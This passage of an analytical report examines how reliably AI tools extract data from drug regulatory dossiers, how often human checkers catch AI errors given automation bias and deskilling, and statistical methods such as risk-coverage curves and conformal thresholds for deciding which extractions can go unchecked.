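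Dossiers are also far longer than journal articles. Missed data was the most common error even in articles of a few pages, and a longer document gives a tool more chances to miss something, such as a patient whose liver failure appears only in an appendix. Helms Andersen and colleagues found no link between an article's length and the number of errors, but they compared articles only with one another, not with documents as long as a dossier. They also excluded scanned documents, which the FDA's staff have to read.

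The data that drug reviewers most need, on efficacy and side effects, may be particularly hard to extract. Murton, Boulton and colleagues, in *Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, tested GPT-4o on published trials. According to Vivekanantha and colleagues, its F1 scores often exceeded 0.85 but fell to between 0.22 and 0.50 for complex data on efficacy and adverse events.

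Some features of dossiers could make extraction easier. Companies write their trial reports to a common international layout and include results that a journal would cut for space, so a tool would less often have to piece together a number from a footnote and a sentence in the text.

An agency can find out which effect is stronger only by testing a tool on its own documents. It could have two people separately extract data from a sample of past dossiers, resolve their differences against the source, and grade the tool's uncorrected output against the result. It would also need to search the source for items that both people and the tool missed.

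## Whether human checkers catch the errors

Requiring a human check can make an agency more willing to use an AI tool without making the tool's output any safer. If the checkers miss most of the errors, the agency has paid for their time and given the public only false reassurance. Sceptics of human oversight think this happens often, and experiments with planted errors partly support them.

### Green's case against required oversight

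In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Many of the algorithms these policies cover make predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result.

Of the 41 policies, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep the discretion to overrule the machine, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

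Green argues that none of these requirements reliably protects anyone. An agency can satisfy the first by having an official approve every result unread. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good results from bad ones, and he cites evidence that they often can't. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. As for meaningful involvement, explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to verify the output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of that bias, which these findings suggest may not be enough.

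Green's second argument is about responsibility. If officials and the public believe that a person will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether the algorithm is good enough to use. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the person. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Because the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

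Green wants an agency to show by experiment that its staff can oversee a tool before adopting it, and then to have the public or an elected body approve the plan. Until an agency has that evidence, he thinks everyone should assume that the oversight doesn't work, but he doesn't want agencies to let algorithms run alone. By Green's standard, the FDA would have to show how many errors experts catch, not just state that they verify AI outputs.

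### Replies to Green

Advocates of human checking can reply that extraction is easier to oversee than prediction. A drug reviewer can look up how many patients had raised liver enzymes, whereas a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will be arrested again. Green says that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, but checking an extracted number is usually easier than extracting it, since comparing it with the right page takes less work than finding the page. The reply is weaker when the extraction has left something out.

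They can also say that an imperfect check is better than none. If a tool gets 20 of 1,000 values wrong and a checker catches half, ten errors remain instead of 20. Whether this answers Green depends on what the agency would have done otherwise. If it adopted the tool only because it could promise a human check, the fair comparison is with the process it used before. If two people working without AI would have left eight errors under that process, adopting the tool has made the agency's records slightly worse.

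Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone where the decision needs little discretion and tests have shown that the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Copying a dose from a table needs very little discretion, so his argument gives some support to people who want to check fewer extractions after good tests, as well as to those who doubt that human checks work as promised.

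### Why checkers miss errors

Green distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a reviewer never looks for the thirteenth patient because the tool listed 12. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it, as when a reviewer approves "21" with a page in front of her that gives 12.

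An answer the tool has already entered can also influence what a checker looks for, an effect called anchoring. Suppose a page reports that 12 patients had severe liver abnormalities and 21 had mild ones, and the tool has entered 21 as the number of severe cases. A checker may scan the page for "21", find it and approve the entry. Someone filling in an empty box would have to look for the severe cases.

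Errors can also be harder to catch when they are rare, so a more accurate tool could make people worse at checking it. If a tool gets one value in 200 wrong, a person who checks 1,000 values will see about five errors among 995 correct entries, and each correct entry gives her a little more reason to expect the next to be correct. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns of a related problem in radiology, where AI that sorts scans by risk changes the proportion of cancers in a radiologist's list, which may subconsciously alter how readily she flags one.

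Time pressure and fatigue can tempt checkers to ask only whether a value looks plausible. People are also more likely to defer to AI when its output is hard to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education. This is a problem for a drug regulator because a count assembled from a footnote and three appendices is harder for a tool to extract than a dose in a table, and is also the kind of value a tired checker is most likely to accept without verifying.

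### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the researchers had only simulated the AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

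*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment with AI that raised false alarms. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The table gives the results of both experiments by reader experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI alarm |
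|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped with both brain scans and mammograms. The very experienced readers ignored the false alarms on brain scans, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings. On mammograms, even very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A warning may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

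These percentages can't be carried over to extraction. The radiologists had to interpret an image, whereas a checker can usually find the right number on a page, which should make errors easier to catch. But 30 per cent of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and checkers may be less alert if their tool makes far fewer errors. These experiments don't show which difference matters more.

### Physicians and faulty language-model advice

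Two randomised trials have tested doctors working with a language model. In the first, which ran from June to August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

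Three physicians who didn't know which group was which graded the answers for diagnostic reasoning. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with faulty advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with error-free advice also named the right diagnosis as its top choice in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the group with faulty advice.

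The average covers all six cases, but the researchers altered only three. If the faulty advice did no harm in the other three, the adjusted gap on the altered cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger still.

But no group in the trial worked without AI. Part of the gap may come from the good advice that only one group received, so the trial can't show how much the faulty advice harmed the physicians' performance compared with working alone. The mammogram figures have the same weakness, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct AI support helped them considerably,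 and incorrect support lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

In the second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy signals could reduce physicians' over-reliance on AI advice. All 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the researchers planted serious errors in its advice on three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

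This is encouraging evidence for directing people's attention to doubtful answers, although the true benefit could be small. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show what happens when the lights are wrong. A green light on a faulty answer might make a physician more likely to accept it.

Doctors may behave differently in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This counts against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have noticed an error, because the result would have been the same if they had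 ignored the chatbot.

### People checking AI-extracted data

No published study appears to have planted errors in AI-extracted data and counted how many a human checker found. Regulators and evidence reviewers need this experiment more than any other, because it would measure the *catch rate*, the share of errors that a checker finds.

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, came fairly close to testing whether human checkers catch AI errors in regulatory review. They asked two graduate students in food science and three in computer science to question a chatbot about food and disease and then verify its answers. The chatbot drew on a database of facts from more than 155,000 scientific papers, which the students could inspect in tables beside the chat. The researchers had planted several faults. One reversed the meaning of positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases,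 so a food that was bad for a condition might appear good for it.

The students tended to anchor on the chatbot's answer and to trust the tables too much. The study could show how checking goes wrong, but it couldn't reliably measure how often checkers catch errors, because it had only five people and the faults varied from one question to the next.

Other studies have had people correct real AI extractions without planted errors. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two participants each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected a tool's extractions from another five, and they did better with the tool. That result doesn't separate the checkers' accuracy from the tool's, because a person who approved everything from a very good tool would also do well. The error rate that Gartlehner and colleagues found after a human check has the same limitation,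 since it counts only the errors that remained.

A second AI system may be unreliable as the checker. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted and asked a language model to find them. The model flagged one of ten wrong publication dates. When the researchers swapped entries between columns or between studies, it approved all 40 affected cells and cited page numbers in support. It also accepted three of four passages of unrelated text. The test covered one model and one set of documents, and newer models may do much better. The same test would work equally well with human checkers.

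### Verification and independent double extraction

Medical records provide some direct evidence that human checkers catch errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Errors were so common in those drafts that checkers had good reason to look for them. Omissions may be particularly hard to identify, according to the review.

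Independent double extraction avoids part of this problem. Suppose a trial report contains 100 relevant facts and the first extractor misses ten. A verifier who compares the 90 recorded facts with their source pages won't notice the missing ten unless she searches the report herself. A second extractor has to search it because she starts with a blank form. If she also misses ten, and their omissions are unrelated, both will miss only about one fact. The other nine that the first extractor missed will appear as differences between the two forms.

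However, two extractors often miss the same items. If each misses ten and both skip a badly labelled appendix, they might have six omissions in common, and comparing their answers would reveal only four of the first person's. Anchoring is less of a problem because neither extractor sees the other's answers.

Trials have given mixed results on how much it helps to have two people extract data independently. *Comparison of single versus double data extraction* (Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, 2006) compared the two methods using 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. In one pair of reviewers, both people extracted the data independently (double extraction). In the other, one person extracted the data and the second verified them. The researchers called this "single" extraction, though two people took part.

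The pair in which one person checked the other's extraction made more errors than the pair who extracted the data independently, a relative difference of 21.7 per cent. If the checking pair had made 20 errors in every 100 items, for example, the independent pair would have made about 16. Independent double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average, according to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*. The choice of method hardly changed the pooled results of the six meta-analyses that used the data.

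That review attributes the difference mainly to inaccurate values, so the trial is poor evidence that independence catches omissions. The trial's answer key may be part of the reason. One reviewer extracted the reference data and an experienced statistician verified them, so the key could have the same gaps as any other verified extraction.

A later trial found that independent double extraction was no more accurate than verification. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues had each of 26 pairs of people extract data from six studies, two by each of three methods. The typical form had 121 items. Independent double extraction and ordinary verification each left errors in 17 per cent of items, while verification with software that linked each item to its place in the article left errors in 18 per cent. Both kinds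 of verification took about 90 minutes per study, compared with 142 for double extraction.

Saldanha and colleagues counted omissions as errors, so if independent extraction had prevented many of them, the overall error rate should have been lower. Perhaps the verifiers read the whole article, which is feasible for a ten-page journal paper but not for a dossier of many thousands of pages. A second, independent search might have a greater advantage with such a dossier, but no trial has shown this.

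Double extraction doesn't remove the errors that both people make. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) bases the conclusion in its title on a crossover trial in which 100 postgraduate students extracted data on side effects.

In all these trials, people checked extractions made by other people. When AI extracts first, its errors show no sign of hesitation, and the verifier may trust it more or less than she would a colleague. Buscemi's and Saldanha's results could both be different under those conditions.

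### Loss of skill

Checkers need to know how to do the work they check. Green cites older research on automation which found that people's skills can deteriorate when a machine takes over part of their job, and that the rest of the job can become harder. Reviewers who seldom read a trial report from start to finish may forget that companies sometimes put the worst cases in an appendix.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become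 cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The researchers suggested that the doctors had come to depend on the AI.

The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. Patients were not randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI, and the 648 patients may have been less likely to have adenomas to begin with. The doctors also did more examinations (1,382, including those with AI, up from 795), and tired doctors may find fewer growths. The detection rate with AI, 25.3 per cent, was also below the rate before AI was introduced. If the AI helped at all, this suggests that something besides lost skill had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

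Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for them to get into the habit of waiting for a signal. A fairer test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare the two groups on similar patients with the AI switched off. An agency could run the same test on its reviewers, using old dossiers.

### Which remedies have evidence

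Links to the source passage are the most common remedy in commercial tools, but in the trial by Saldanha and colleagues they made verification neither more accurate nor faster. In that trial, people created the links by marking the article as they extracted data. Links supplied by an AI tool could save more time, because the checker wouldn't otherwise know which passage the tool had used, but they could also mislead the checker by pointing to a page that contains the wrong number. Links are still useful as an audit trail, because they let someone else find the source years later.

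Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer has more support. Green, who is otherwise pessimistic, cites experiments in which this improved the decisions of people working with algorithms. But people still sometimes defer to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then saw an AI system's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. Their first ratings were on record, so a supervisor could see which ones they had changed after seeing the AI's assessment.

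Checkers who extract data by hand before seeing the AI's answer use up most of the time that AI saves. In the systematic review *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people nevertheless extracted the data independently and consulted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only when they had finished.

Lee and colleagues built a less demanding version, which shows the user the evidence before the chatbot's answer. In a drug review, the checker would see the page and form her own view of the number before the tool's entry appeared. Six people with experience in food science tried the system, and some inspected the evidence first and traced discrepancies back to it. But they could not check for information that was missing from both the search results and their own knowledge, so the method doesn't solve the problem of omissions.

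Planting errors can measure how well any of these arrangements works. Airports already do this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays and records whether the screener notices them. Drapeau proposes testing drug manufacturers' reviewers this way, and the method would suit regulators too. An agency could alter some correct extractions and delete others to imitate omissions. It would have to log every change and restore the correct values before anyone used the record.

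The sample of planted errors needs to be fairly large. If a checker finds 30 of 50, her measured catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 per cent. The planted errors must also resemble the tool's real ones, since a dose wrongly recorded as 5,000 milligrams is much easier to notice than one recorded as 50 instead of 25. Even then, the test may overstate the checker's usual catch rate, because people who know that some errors are planted probably look harder, and planting makes errors more common. Planting errors permanently could therefore also help to keep an agency's staff alert.

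Rotating tasks might limit both boredom and loss of skill. Reviewers could check AI output for an hour and then do something else, and extract one dossier in ten entirely by hand. None of the trials described here tested rotation. Even if it did not help, an agency could compare the manual extractions with the tool's output on the same dossiers and look for facts the tool had missed.

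## How to calculate when extractions can go unchecked

If an agency stops checking some extractions, errors will remain both among the items nobody checks and among those where the checkers miss something. The residual error is the sum of the two:

residual error = c·r + (1 − c)·s·(1 − d)

Here c is coverage, the share of items accepted without a check, and r is the error rate among those items. People check the remaining 1 − c. Before checking, the error rate among these remaining items is s, and d is the share of their errors that the checkers catch.

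### A case with 10,000 extractions

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 extractions and gets 200 of them wrong. The agency accepts the 6,000 with the highest confidence scores without checking them, and 0.5 per cent of these, or 30, are wrong. The other 170 errors are among the 4,000 items that people check, an error rate of 4.25 per cent. If the checkers catch 80 per cent of these errors, they correct 136 and miss 34. The finished record then contains 64 errors, a residual error of 0.64 per cent.

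If people checked all 10,000 items and caught the same share of errors, 40 errors would remain. The agency has therefore saved 6,000 checks and accepted 24 more errors, or one for every 250 checks saved.

The catch rate of 80 per cent is invented, since no published study appears to have measured one for AI extractions. The comparison depends heavily on it:

| Catch rate | Errors left, 4,000 checked | Errors left, all checked |
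|---|---|---|
| 50% | 115 | 100 |
| 80% | 64 | 40 |
| 90% | 47 | 20 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 |

Full checking has the biggest advantage when the checkers are good. If they miss half the errors, checking the 6,000 accepted items as well removes only 15 more. An agency that checks only the 4,000 doubtful items could spend some of the time it saves on checking them more carefully. If this raised the catch rate to about 94 per cent, the record would contain about 40 errors, as few as under full checking at 80 per cent. Even perfect checkers would leave the 30 errors in the accepted items, because they never see those items.

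In *BatteryLake*, Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026) use a simpler version of the formula for a system that extracts facts about battery experiments. They assume that reviewers are always right, so d equals 1 and only c·r remains. In the example, that would give 30 errors instead of 64. They acknowledge that their own figure depends on this assumption.

The formula also leaves out two kinds of error. Checkers sometimes change a correct value to a wrong one. If they did so once in every 1,000 correct values, full checking would add about ten errors and partial checking about four. Omissions are a bigger problem because they have no confidence score. The agency has to estimate the number of omissions separately by searching a sample of the source documents, unless the form has a box for every fact, so that a missing one shows up as a blank.

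### When a check is worth its cost

Whether 24 extra errors are acceptable depends on what they would do. Let p be the probability that an item is wrong, L the loss if the error stays in the record, and k the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. A check removes a share d of that loss, so it is worth making when

p·d·L > k

which is the same as checking whenever p is greater than k/(d·L).

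Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80 per cent of errors. If a wrong dose causes an average loss of $10,000, the agency should check any dose with more than a 0.0625 per cent chance of being wrong, or one in 1,600. If a wrong postcode for a trial site causes an average loss of $50, the agency should check only postcodes with more than a 12.5 per cent chance of being wrong, or one in eight. The agency should therefore set a threshold for each field, because a tool that gets 0.5 per cent of both wrong makes errors far too often for its doses to go unchecked but is easily accurate enough for its postcodes to.

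Error rates also differ between fields, even for one tool and one kind of document. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had GPT-4.1 extract drug names, conditions, side effects and similar items from 1,000 FDA drug labels. Of the 110,664 extractions they analysed, 2.3 per cent were wrong. In the section on adverse reactions the figure was about 1.3 per cent, but in the section on use in children it was 25.7 per cent. That section supplied fewer than 2 per cent of the extractions and about a fifth of the errors. An agency that required an error rate below 5 per cent overall would have accepted everything, including a set of facts about children of which a quarter were wrong. (Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, judged which extractions were right, so these rates are themselves estimates.)

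Zhu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group of fields. Their threshold for a battery's chemistry and capacity is so strict that people almost always review those fields, while more descriptive fields are accepted automatically.

L is the hardest number to supply because someone has to put a figure on an injury to a patient, which is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. An agency that declines to name a figure still implies one when it decides whether to check a field, and stating the figure lets other people dispute it. For example, if the agency leaves a field unchecked at an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and a check would cost $5 and catch 80 per cent of errors, it is acting as though an error costs less than $1,250.

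Under this rule, the agency should check fewer extractions when its checkers miss more errors. If the catch rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the threshold for doses doubles to 0.125 per cent, because each check catches half as many errors for the same money. For doses, though, the agency should try to improve the check before it checks fewer of them. The cost of a check also varies. Once a reviewer has the right page open to check the dose, she can check the number of patients beside it for much less than $5.

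### How many checked items support a claim

Before an agency leaves a field unchecked, it needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. To get this evidence, people usually compare a random sample of extractions with the source documents. Finding no errors in the sample doesn't show that the tool makes none.

If the true error rate is 1 per cent, the chance that n independent extractions are all correct is 0.99 to the power of n, which falls just below 5 per cent at 299 extractions. With a higher error rate, the chance would be even smaller. So an agency that checks 299 extractions and finds no errors can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995 extractions without an error. When a check finds no errors, dividing three by the number of extractions checked gives the approximate upper limit on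 the error rate at 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Extractions needed if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% (the postcode threshold) | 23 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.5% | 598 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.0625% (the dose threshold) | 4,792 |

An agency could therefore test postcodes in a morning, but it would need nearly 5,000 correctly extracted doses to justify leaving doses unchecked. A small agency may never collect that many, and would then have to keep checking doses even if the tool was good enough.

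The zero-error test can also fail good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted maximum, has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting all 299 extractions right. An agency can allow for this by planning a larger sample, because one error in 473 extractions, or two in 628, also supports a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The agency must choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors before it starts. If it kept checking until the results were good enough, a bad tool would have many chances to pass.

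These figures are correct only if the checker finds every error in the sample. If she finds only 80 per cent of them, the agency needs 373 extractions with no detected errors, rather than 299, to support the 1 per cent claim.

### Why errors cluster within documents

The calculation also assumes that extraction errors are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose an agency checks 30 extractions from each of ten dossiers. If one dossier has a badly scanned table, the tool may get many values wrong in that dossier and none in the others. The agency has checked 300 extractions but sampled only ten dossiers, and if all ten happened to be clearly scanned, it would underestimate the tool's error rate.

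The knee-surgery test by Vivekanantha and colleagues shows this pattern. One of the eight articles accounted for six of the 15 fields that both models got wrong, and another accounted for 11 of the 28 that both got only partly right.

Statisticians measure the problem with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the sample an agency needs. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) estimated a design effect between 1.84 and 2.45 for data that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from receipts and forms. For receipts, it was 2.15 at the threshold used in the paper. At 2.15, the agency would need roughly 299 × 2.15, or 643, extractions without an error to support the 1 per cent claim.

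A receipt in that collection yielded about 17 fields. A dossier can yield thousands, so the design effect could be much larger if the agency takes many extractions from each one. The agency can reduce this effect by spreading the sample across more dossiers. Checking one extraction from each of 300 dossiers provides more information about the tool than checking 30 from each of ten, but it takes more work because the checker has to open 300 dossiers.

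### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

So far, the agency has either accepted every item in a field or checked them all. It can do better if the tool's confidence scores separate likely errors from safe items within the field. In *selective prediction*, a program answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains, which here means passing the item to a person. The "undecided" results in draft Annex 22 apply the same idea. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace selective prediction to a 1970 paper by Chow, who weighed the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of not answering.

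A *risk–coverage curve* shows how the error rate among accepted extractions changes as the agency lowers the confidence threshold and accepts more of them. Coverage is on the horizontal axis and the error rate is on the vertical axis. The next table gives five points on the curve for the invented tool with 200 errors in 10,000 extractions. The last two columns again assume that checkers catch 80 per cent of errors.

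| Accepted unchecked | Errors among them | Error rate among them | Errors left among the checked items | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 40 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 40 | 42 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | 34 | 64 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% | 24 | 104 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 0 | 200 |

Skipping the first 2,000 checks lets through about two errors, while skipping the last 2,000 lets through 96. The average error rate among accepted items can therefore hide a group that needs checking. Suppose an error costs $1,000, so that the cost rule calls for a check above an error rate of 0.625 per cent. The 6,000 accepted items have an average rate of 0.5 per cent, which is below that threshold. But the safest 2,000 contain only two of the 30 errors, so the other 4,000 have an error rate of 0.7 per cent and the agency should check them.

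These figures depend on how well the scores rank the items. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, the 6,000 items accepted without checking would have the same error rate as the rest and would include 120 errors. The checkers would miss another 16, leaving 136 errors in the record instead of 64.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that even with the best possible scores, an agency must send at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the items to people, where μ is the tool's overall error rate and α is the error rate the agency will tolerate among accepted items. For the invented tool, with an error rate of 2 per cent and a tolerance of 0.5 per cent, this is about 1.5 per cent, or 151 items, but the agency in the example has to check 4,000. Almost all of that checking is needed because the scores can't pick out the errors, so better scores could save the agency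 more work than a modest gain in accuracy.

An agency needs to choose the threshold on one set of documents and measure its performance on another. If it tries 50 thresholds on one set and keeps the one that looks best, part of the apparent success will be luck. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends testing the chosen threshold only once on the second set. In Gurram's tests on receipts, he aimed for at most 10 per cent error among accepted fields. When he built a confidence score and set its threshold on the same data, the true error rate averaged 12.7 per cent and exceeded the target in 95 per cent of his 40 random divisions of the data. When he used separate documents for the two steps, the average fell to 9.2 per cent, but the tool accepted 27 per cent of the fields instead of 42 per cent.

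Developers sometimes skip this step. In *SAGE*, Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) describe a company's system that extracts rules from client guidelines and automatically approves high-scoring outputs. They chose its thresholds using all 120 of their documents, arguing that holding some back would have left too little variety. They also had no answer key, although an expert inspected the outputs from 10 to 15 documents. Their reported hallucination rate of 3.2 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform on new documents.

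### What conformal methods guarantee

Even with separate test documents, an agency can choose a threshold that is too lenient because its sample happened to be easy. *Conformal* methods allow for chance variation in the sample when setting the threshold, and they don't require the confidence scores to be accurate probabilities. If the scores are poor, the method should accept fewer extractions unchecked rather than let through too many errors.

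Gurram describes a simple version. The agency takes a set of extractions whose correct values it knows and looks for the lowest threshold at which

(1 + errors accepted) / (1 + items accepted) ≤ the target

With a target of 1 per cent, a threshold that accepts 400 items, three of them wrong, qualifies because (3 + 1)/(400 + 1) is just under 1 per cent. With four errors it would fail. If no threshold qualifies, people check every item.

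The guarantee holds only on average. If many agencies each followed the procedure once, their error rates would average no more than 1 per cent, but any one agency could have a higher rate. With no errors, the simple rule is satisfied after 99 accepted items, whereas an agency needs 299 to be 95 per cent confident that its own error rate is no more than 1 per cent. In Gurram's main test on receipts, with a target of 10 per cent, the average error rate was 9.6 per cent, but the rate exceeded the target in almost half of the random divisions of the data.

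Other conformal methods offer a guarantee for the individual agency, such as 90 per cent confidence that its own error rate is below the target. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), on financial documents, applies one such method, Learn-Then-Test, separately to each type of field. Learn-Then-Test accepts a threshold only if the data are strong enough to rule out an error rate above the target.

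Fewer fields can go unchecked under the stronger guarantee. In Gurram's experiment, the share accepted without a check fell from 32 per cent under the average guarantee to 17 per cent under the individual one, and to 14 per cent after he corrected for clustering. When he treated whole receipts as the independent units, which he considers the only assumption that fits the data, the share fell to 6 per cent, and in 19 of the 40 divisions the method accepted nothing. Part of the drop is due to the weaker confidence score he used for the stricter methods. The task was also unusually hard, as the model got only 49 per cent of the fields right. Gurram works for an AI company, and the paper is a preprint.

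All these methods assume that the test items and the future items are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that shuffling them together wouldn't change any of the statistics. The guarantee no longer holds if the documents or the software change afterwards. Kotte found that the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases when he applied a threshold from one dataset to another.

Shrestha and Kim applied conformal thresholds to extractions from drug labels. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a single threshold for all sections rejected every extraction, because no level of confidence picked out a group that was 99 per cent correct. At 3 per cent it accepted all of them, because the overall error rate was 2.3 per cent. Separate thresholds for each section, with a tolerance of 5 per cent, were more useful. People had to check none of the extractions about adverse reactions, 42 per cent of those about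 contraindications, 60 per cent of those about drug interactions and all of those about use in children.

They also tested two models on 100 chest X-ray reports with a tolerance of 10 per cent. Both exceeded it, with error rates among accepted extractions of 12.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 13.0 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. One likely reason is that their rule takes the lowest threshold that meets the tolerance on the calibration data and, unlike Gurram's, adds no allowance for chance.

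No conformal method can correct a faulty answer key, because the guarantee covers only disagreement with that key. Gurram had three people re-examine some of his automatic labels, and 21 per cent of the receipt fields marked as errors turned out to be correct. These mistakes made his thresholds too strict. If a key instead marked wrong values as correct, the thresholds would be too lenient without the agency knowing.

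### The Checking Problem

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, applied this reasoning to the work of financial firms and measured how much output people would have to review. He tested four AI models on six tasks, such as extracting the terms of an investment fund and reconciling account balances. Each model did each task in three set-ups, and he ran each of the 72 configurations three times. In the plain set-up, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its sources, give a confidence level and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The third added a pass in which the model checked its own output.

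Ahuja then calculated how much review would be needed to leave no more than 1 per cent of all items wrong. He did this once by choosing the threshold after seeing where the errors were, and once, more realistically, by choosing it on half the cases and applying it to the other half.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Burden with hindsight | Realistic burden | Tolerance held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
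| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 |
| Plus self-check | 94.8% | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 |

Asking for citations and confidence halved the review burden without making the tool more accurate. Ahuja concludes that the value of such a tool depends less on how often it is right than on how much of its output people must still check. The scores behind this reduction were fairly poor. Given one correct and one wrong answer, they ranked the correct one higher about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The self-check reduced the burden by another five percentage points, but it took almost twice as long and exceeded the tolerance once more.

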